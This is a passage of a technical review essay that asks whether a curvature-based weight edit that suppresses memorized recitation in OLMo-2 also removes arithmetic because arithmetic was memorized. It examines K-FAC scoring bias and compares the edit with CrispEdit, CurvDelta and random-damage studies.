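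Tasks failed in much the same order under different kinds of damage. Within a model, the median correlation between these orders was 0.90 for two kinds of random damage, and 0.875 between random damage and the three compression methods. Sums became more fragile with each extra number to add, in all 20 combinations of model and damage compared. Accumulating errors would explain this, and might also explain why the edited OLMo-2 did worse on multistep arithmetic than on GSM8K. In the formula, $n$ would then be proportional to the number of steps.

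Exact recitation should be fragile for the same reason. If damage leaves each token with a 95% chance of being right, the model recites a 48-token passage correctly only about 9% of the time. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing attention heads also suppresses recitation. In GPT-2 XL, removing heads at random left fewer recited passages than removing only redundant ones (330 against 473), but it raised perplexity from 10 to 147. Suppressing recitation is therefore easy, and the curvature edit is notable for doing so with a fairly small loss of general ability.

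Two other features of the curvature edit's results also appear after random damage:

- **Rare facts fail first.** Among capital cities that a model originally knew, those that appeared more often with their country in a large training corpus were more likely to survive. Damaged models also drifted toward familiar answers. When they named the wrong capital, it was usually a more common name than the right one.
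- **Writing an answer fails before choosing one.** Fragility was about 1.5 times as high when the model had to write the answer as when it could choose from a list. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) likewise found that pruned models often fail to produce an answer that they can still pick out.

So the survival of common facts after the curvature edit is weak evidence that low curvature indicates rare ones. The answer options may also partly explain the small losses on CommonsenseQA and on OpenBookQA without the supporting fact.

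The best predictor of fragility that Wang and Bagci found was the original model's margin, which is how far the log probability of the right answer exceeds that of its nearest rival. A task's average margin explained a median of 63% of the differences in fragility. This makes it more likely that open-book questions survive because copying gives a stronger signal than recall. But a narrow margin doesn't show where an answer came from, since the model could have stored a sum weakly or calculated it imprecisely.

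Tasks don't always fail in the shared order. Under GPTQ, the order differed greatly from one model to another. The order also held less well for long answers, and pruning made multi-step reasoning more fragile. The mathematics benchmarks that Xu and colleagues used require long answers, which may be why calibration text could change the order so much there. BSN is another exception because it spared arithmetic at a similar perplexity, but it removed very few weights and its training penalized harm to other text.

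The order of the losses probably depends more on how securely OLMo-2 held each ability than on curvature. A direct test would be to add random noise to the gate and up matrices of layers 23–25 until perplexity reached 22.84, the level after the curvature edit. If accuracy on two-digit sums then fell by about a quarter and accuracy on Boolean expressions did not, low-curvature components would not be needed to explain the original result. If both fell equally, the choice of components would matter.

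## Whether the edit is too coarse to support the conclusion

Merullo and colleagues don't claim to know what the deleted components do. They write that components with low curvature "could correspond to precise and sophisticated structure" rather than memorized content, and they cite the helices that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. Goodfire calls the method "not yet mature" and says it can be "heavy-handed". If the edit deletes precise mechanisms along with memorized text, a fall in arithmetic scores isn't evidence that the model had memorized the answers.

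### Why rarely used components get low scores

If a component matters on only a fraction $p$ of tokens, its average curvature is $p$ times its curvature on those tokens, whatever it computes. This would be true even if the researchers had measured curvature exactly.

K-FAC can make the score much lower still, because it multiplies two separate averages. Let $x = v \cdot a$ be how far the input extends along the component's input direction, and $y = u \cdot g$ how sensitive the loss is to its output. Suppose that on the tokens that use the component, $x^2$ averages $\alpha$, $y^2$ averages $\beta$, and the two are unrelated. On all other tokens both are zero. Then:

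$$\begin{aligned}
\text{exact curvature:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[y^2x^2] = p\,\alpha\beta \\
\text{the two separate averages:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[x^2] = p\,\alpha, \quad \mathbb{E}[y^2] = p\,\beta \\
\text{K-FAC estimate:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[y^2]\,\mathbb{E}[x^2] = p^2\alpha\beta \\
\text{estimate divided by exact value:}\quad & p
\end{aligned}$$

For a component used on one token in a thousand, the K-FAC estimate is 1,000 times too low. This follows from the formula, but no one has reported it for OLMo-2.

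An error of this size can reverse the order of two components. Suppose the first is active on every token but has little effect, with $\alpha\beta = 0.01$. Its exact curvature and its K-FAC score are both 0.01. The second is active on one token in a thousand but has a large effect there, with $\alpha\beta = 100$. Its exact curvature is 0.1, ten times that of the first, but its K-FAC score is 0.0001, a hundredth of the first's. The procedure would therefore delete the second component before the first, even though deleting the second does more harm on average if the two coefficients are the same size.

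The error is this large only when the input and the gradient are both confined to the same few tokens. If the input extends along $v$ on all text and only the gradient is confined, K-FAC is accurate. A component that adds numbers may be fairly close to the worst case, because it should receive a strong input mainly when there are two numbers to combine, and its output should affect the loss mainly when the next token is their sum.

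The same is true of a component that serves a single memorized passage. If $p$ is one in a million, its K-FAC score is a million times too low, so K-FAC widens the gap between memorized passages and arithmetic. A cutoff inside that gap would separate the two. But the components that a model uses all the time score much higher than either, so a cutoff set at 60% of the total score may easily fall above both.

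#### A correction to K-FAC

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, the refinement that Ruis and colleagues used for their influence functions, would correct the scores. It uses the same input and output directions but measures the average of $(u_i \cdot g)^2(v_j \cdot a)^2$ directly for each component in a second pass over the text. In the derivation above, this gives the exact value, $p\,\alpha\beta$. The method stores one number per component, which takes about as much memory as the weight matrix. The rare component would still have a low score, but only in proportion to how rarely the model uses it.

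It is unclear how much this would change in practice. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on a small image classifier, which was trained to recognize handwritten digits and then clothes, using curvature to protect its accuracy on digits. Both versions came reasonably close to the results with a much more exact curvature matrix. But each digit makes up about a tenth of the pictures, so a component that serves only one digit has a $p$ of about 0.1, and its K-FAC score is too low by a factor of only ten. Language has far rarer patterns, for which the score could be too low by a much larger factor.

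#### Was arithmetic rare in the sample?

The argument from rarity fails if the text that Merullo and colleagues used to measure curvature contained plenty of arithmetic. They took about 20 million tokens from OLMo's training mixtures, which differ greatly in how much mathematics they contain. If mathematics made up 1% of the sample, as the main mathematical sources do in OLMo-2's pretraining data, that would be about 200,000 tokens. If it made up 20.8%, as in mid-training, that would be about four million. If one mathematical token in 20 is the result of a calculation, $p$ is 0.0005 in the first case and about 0.01 in the second.

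If the sample contained more arithmetic, rarity would be a much weaker explanation for the harm to arithmetic, though the scores could still be low if the model is nearly certain of most results. The specialised-computation and lookup explanations would be more plausible, because the edit would have removed arithmetic despite its frequent use. Anyone with the sample could check how common arithmetic is by counting the sums in it.

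The coarse-edit explanation also has difficulty with Boolean expressions. They are surely rarer in ordinary text than sums, but the model was not measurably worse at evaluating them after the edit, so a task's rarity isn't enough to make the edit harm it. To fit this result, the explanation has to assume that the model evaluates such expressions with widely used components or outside the edited layers.

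#### Useful features can look like noise

Bernstein and colleagues give a more precise account of how a useful feature can end up among the directions that hold memorized noise. Their linear model has $r$ useful features and $d$ meaningless ones, each with a variance of 1, and it learns from $n$ examples with some wrong labels. A useful feature gets mixed up with the meaningless ones if its variance is below

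$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}$$

With 100 meaningless features and $n - r = 400$, the threshold is 1.5. A useful feature with a variance of 1.4 is stronger than any meaningless one, but an edit that deletes the weakest directions will still remove part of it.

Deleting some directions improves the model's predictions when many labels are wrong, but any deletion makes them worse when few are. This fits the results of the Goodfire edit, which improved the image classifier with random labels but made OLMo-2 worse at ordinary prediction.

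### The search chose layers for their effect on recitation

Merullo and colleagues chose the three layers and the 60% cutoff mainly because those settings suppressed recitation without damaging the model too much overall. They weren't looking for settings that would harm arithmetic, so selective reporting doesn't explain the loss in arithmetic. But their search may have led them to a part of the model where several abilities are vulnerable for the same reason.

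To recite a passage, a model must produce the exact token at every position. The best place to disrupt this may be wherever late layers select between similar candidates, such as two dates or two surnames. A sum and a trivia answer also require one exact token. In Llama 3 8B, layers 23–25 are among those that raise the score of the correct number. Arithmetic and fact recall could therefore have suffered because they use the same layers as recitation, even if the model performs each task differently.

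The best place to edit varies between models and methods. In Goodfire's image classifier it was the first and last layers, and for the SVD edit of OLMo-2 7B it was layer 21. Bernstein and colleagues also tried combining the layers of their own classifier, which they had trained with wrong labels on a tenth of the pictures. When they measured curvature on correctly labelled pictures alone, the highest-curvature directions across the whole network mostly served the real task. When they used the full training set, these directions served both the real task and the memorized labels, and they could separate the two only within individual layers.

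Merullo and colleagues report benchmark scores only for the most severe cutoff they tried, so we also can't tell how closely the loss in arithmetic is tied to the loss in recitation. If a milder cutoff had already stopped most recitation while leaving arithmetic intact, the two would be easy to separate, and the loss in arithmetic would be a side effect of deleting too much. If arithmetic fell along with recitation at every cutoff, the two would be much more closely connected.

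One result counts against an explanation based on location alone. Within the edited layers, two-digit sums disproportionately activated the components with the lowest curvature, compared with those with the highest. If the layers were just important for arithmetic, there would be no reason to expect this. However, Merullo and colleagues warn that their estimates of the smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unstable. They say this doesn't affect the edit, which is reasonable because the edit deletes everything below the cutoff regardless of the exact order. But the instability could affect the activation comparison, which depends on knowing which components are in the lowest half.

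### Comparisons that the Goodfire paper lacks

Several comparisons would help to show whether curvature matters, and the paper includes only some of them:

| Comparison | Recitation and perplexity | Arithmetic and other task scores |
|---|---|---|
| BSN on the 7B model | Reported | Reported |
| SVD edit on the 7B model | Reported | Not reported |
| Curvature edit on the 1B model | Reported | Not reported |
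| Other layers | Used to choose settings | Not reported |
| Cutoffs from 60% to 90% | Used to choose settings | Not reported |
| Random deletions of equal size | Not reported | Not reported |
| Curvature measured on arithmetic text | Not reported | Not reported |

BSN is the only other edit with task scores, so the case for a specific effect depends heavily on it. BSN lowered task scores in a different pattern, which shows that general damage alone doesn't explain the pattern in the paper. But BSN suppressed far fewer of the historical quotes, so it can't show whether an equally broad edit that ignored curvature would have spared arithmetic too.

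A random deletion would be a better comparison, but deleting the same number of components might break the model. If the curvature edit deletes most of the components in a matrix, a random deletion of that size would also remove most of the high-curvature ones. Random damage that produces the same perplexity as the edit would avoid this problem.

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *CurvDelta*, using retraining instead of deletion. They trained a Llama model with three billion weights to forget a tenth of a set of invented author profiles. Training could change the weights only along low-curvature directions in one version, high-curvature directions in a second, and random directions in a third, with the same number of directions in each. The low-curvature version forgot the profiles more thoroughly than the other two and kept its score on what it was supposed to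 remember. With the largest training steps, the other two lost some of that score and still forgot less.

Curvature therefore mattered in this experiment, as well as the number of directions available. That supports Goodfire's general approach, but the forgetting test didn't measure arithmetic, so it provides little evidence about it. Training can also find a small change that removes the target, whereas the Goodfire edit deletes every component below the cutoff.

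### Using low-curvature directions for something new

If low-curvature components hold the model's arithmetic, changing them should be dangerous. CrispEdit does exactly this, and arithmetic survives.

Ikram and colleagues designed CrispEdit to correct facts in a model without harming its other abilities. They use K-FAC on samples of Wikipedia text to estimate curvature for the down-projection matrices of five MLP layers. They then train the model on the new facts, removing the high-curvature components from each weight update before applying it. CrispEdit thus stores new facts in the low-curvature components, whereas Goodfire deletes those components and keeps the rest.

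They applied 3,000 changes from each of three collections of facts to Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table compares CrispEdit with ordinary training on the same facts. "Facts learned" is the share of changes for which the edited model gave an acceptable answer in a question-and-answer format.

| Source of facts | Facts learned, ordinary training | Facts learned, CrispEdit | GSM8K, ordinary training | GSM8K, CrispEdit |
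|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 46.8% | 80.5% | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| CounterFact | 12.3% | 79.4% | 18.0% | 76.5% |
| WikiBigEdit | 23.3% | 77.0% | 59.0% | 74.0% |

The unedited model scored 73.5% on GSM8K, so CrispEdit did no visible harm to arithmetic. The scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions and a standard error of about three points, too large for the small gains to be meaningful.

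The protection also worked reasonably well with as few as 100 text samples, and when the protected components accounted for only 50% of the total score. A hundred Wikipedia passages presumably contain very few sums, so CrispEdit could change components that the sample did not particularly link to arithmetic, and the model could still do arithmetic.

#### Small changes and complete deletion

These results don't show that the low-curvature directions are free, in the sense that the model uses them for nothing. CrispEdit adjusts weights, while the Goodfire edit removes whole components, and the distance makes a large difference. Xiao and colleagues derive an upper limit on the harm from a change $\Delta W$ that stays within low-curvature directions:

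$$\text{harm} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$$

Here $\kappa$ is the highest curvature among the directions that training may change, and $\lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared changes to the weights. Deleting a component changes its coefficient by its full size. If training instead changes each coefficient by a tenth of its size, the limit is 100 times lower. A model could therefore tolerate thousands of small adjustments to the components it uses for addition but fail when those components are deleted.

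The formula assumes that curvature stays constant and that K-FAC is accurate. In the experiment with author profiles, Xiao and colleagues found that the K-FAC estimate rose and fell with the real change in the model's predictions but underestimated it. Ikram and colleagues recalculated the curvature of their small image classifier whenever its weights had changed by more than 25%, because the old estimate was no longer accurate enough. Merullo and colleagues measured curvature once and deleted all the chosen components together, so their edit is much more likely to go beyond the region where low curvature means low harm.

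CrispEdit also differs from the Goodfire edit in the model, layers and matrices it changes. Its changes may not stay entirely within the low-curvature directions. Xiao and colleagues point out that Adam, a common training algorithm, rescales each weight's change separately, which can push the total change outside the permitted directions even if every gradient was inside them. Their own method, CurvDelta, restricts the total change itself.

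#### A general skill in low-curvature directions

CurvDelta provides more direct evidence about what low-curvature directions can hold. Xiao and colleagues estimated curvature from 256 samples of web text, then trained Llama 2 7B on 100,000 worked mathematics problems. For the version in the last row, they restricted weight changes to directions with low curvature on that text.

| Training | GSM8K (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
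|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary training | 59.3 | 44.9 |
| Ordinary training with web text mixed in | 61.2 | 59.8 |
| CrispEdit | 60.1 | 51.0 |
| CurvDelta | 58.4 | 58.7 |

The model learned to solve new word problems almost as well with the restriction as without it. Low-curvature directions can therefore hold a skill that works on problems outside the training data. Applying the Goodfire edit to this model, with curvature measured on web text, would probably remove much of that skill, because predicting web text would seldom require it. The resulting drop in GSM8K accuracy would not be evidence that the model had memorized the answers.

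This is the best available support for the coarse-edit explanation, but the starting score of exactly zero suggests that the model wasn't answering in the format the test required. Some of the gain may have come from learning to write out solutions, using arithmetic that the model could already do with other components.

Changing the low-curvature directions does some harm to stored facts, as Merullo and colleagues would expect. The model's TriviaQA score fell by 5.7 points when it learned mathematics with CurvDelta, much less than the 19.5 points it lost in ordinary training. The loss also depends on the new material. It was only 1.3 points when Xiao and colleagues used CurvDelta to teach the same model to write code.

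Mixing web text into the training data also protected facts, and did slightly better than using curvature on both tests. But in a smaller model, Gemma 3 1B, it lowered the TriviaQA score from 35.7% to 13.9%, while CurvDelta lowered it only to 32.5%. The two methods' GSM8K scores in that model were almost the same.

### Lost content or lost access

A model may fail at a task because the edit removed something the task requires or made what remains harder to use. Benchmark scores look the same in both cases.

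The edited OLMo-2 recited longer stretches of memorized text when Merullo and colleagues changed the position of the prompts, which is some evidence that the edit blocked access to the text rather than erasing it. They didn't run a similar test for arithmetic or facts. Goodfire suggests, as future work, training some useful abilities back into the edited model.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, studied spurious forgetting, in which a model seems to lose facts that it still stores. They trained a transformer on two groups of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on new biographies whose answers resembled those of group B. Recall of group A collapsed, then partly recovered as training on the new biographies continued. Later it declined slowly. The facts about group A must have survived the collapse, because nothing in the new training data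 could have restored them.

A simple model explains the collapse. The vector that represents each person has a part in common with all the others and a part of its own. While the model learns the new facts, training moves the internal vectors for all the old facts in roughly the same direction:

$$\text{change in each old vector} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the shared fraction and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. This pushes the model toward the kind of answer that the new biographies have. But because every vector moves by the same amount, the differences between them survive, and those differences contain the facts. Even at the lowest point, the simple model still ranked the right answer first for most of the old facts, if only answers from the right group counted. Subtracting the common movement prevented the collapse in the transformer.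 In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight change restored old facts.

#### Could this have happened to arithmetic?

The Goodfire edit could have a similar effect, although it deletes weights instead of training them. Let $D$ be the part of a weight matrix that the edit removes. For an input vector $x$, the layer then loses $Dx$. If $m$ is the average input at the point where the model answers a sum, and $r$ is what is particular to one sum, then

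$$Dx = Dm + Dr$$

The first part of the loss is the same for every sum, so adding a single fixed vector to the layer's output would undo it. The second part differs from one sum to the next and may contain information the model needs to produce the right number.

For ordinary text, the shared part, $Dm$, should be small, because the edit mostly removes components that ordinary inputs barely activate or whose outputs barely affect the loss. It could be larger for arithmetic, which activates the low-curvature components disproportionately. Adding back $Dm$ alone would show how much it matters. If that restored the missing quarter of two-digit sums, the edit would have mainly shifted the model away from correct answers it could still compute. No improvement would suggest that the edit had disrupted something specific to each sum.

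Brief retraining would be a less precise test, and it is easier to interpret for facts than for arithmetic. If researchers retrained the edited model on 500 of the facts it had lost and it then recalled many of the others, those others must still have been in the weights, because a model can't infer who composed one opera from who composed another. Recovery on new sums would show that the model didn't need to see each answer again, but it might have learned a new method of addition instead of regaining the old one. Comparing its progress with that of a model that had never been good at sums would help distinguish the two, since regaining the old method should take much less training.

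Arithmetic doesn't always recover easily after weights are removed. Minitron, the pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B, was still poor at arithmetic after long retraining. But removing half of a model's layers is far more drastic than changing two matrices in each of three layers, so the edited OLMo-2 might recover much faster.

### Evidence from other models

Merullo and colleagues report the losses in arithmetic and fact recall only for OLMo-2 7B. They tested the claim about recitation on the 1B version as well, so that claim has wider support.

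Bernstein and colleagues come closest to an independent replication. They found memorized content in the low-curvature directions of other kinds of network, but those networks were far too small to show the contrast between arithmetic, facts and logic.

*K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, the outside project to reproduce the edit, uses OLMo-2 1B. It lists expected results based on the Goodfire paper, not its own measurements. Its evaluation covers only recitation and perplexity, so even a successful reproduction would not test the arithmetic result.

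How a model was trained may also affect the result. Merullo and colleagues trained several versions of their image classifier with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. With more weight decay, memorized and ordinary pictures tended to differ more in how strongly they activated high- and low-curvature components, and the difference rose sharply at about the amount used in the main experiment. If language models behave the same way, the same edit could remove different abilities from two models of the same size but different training.
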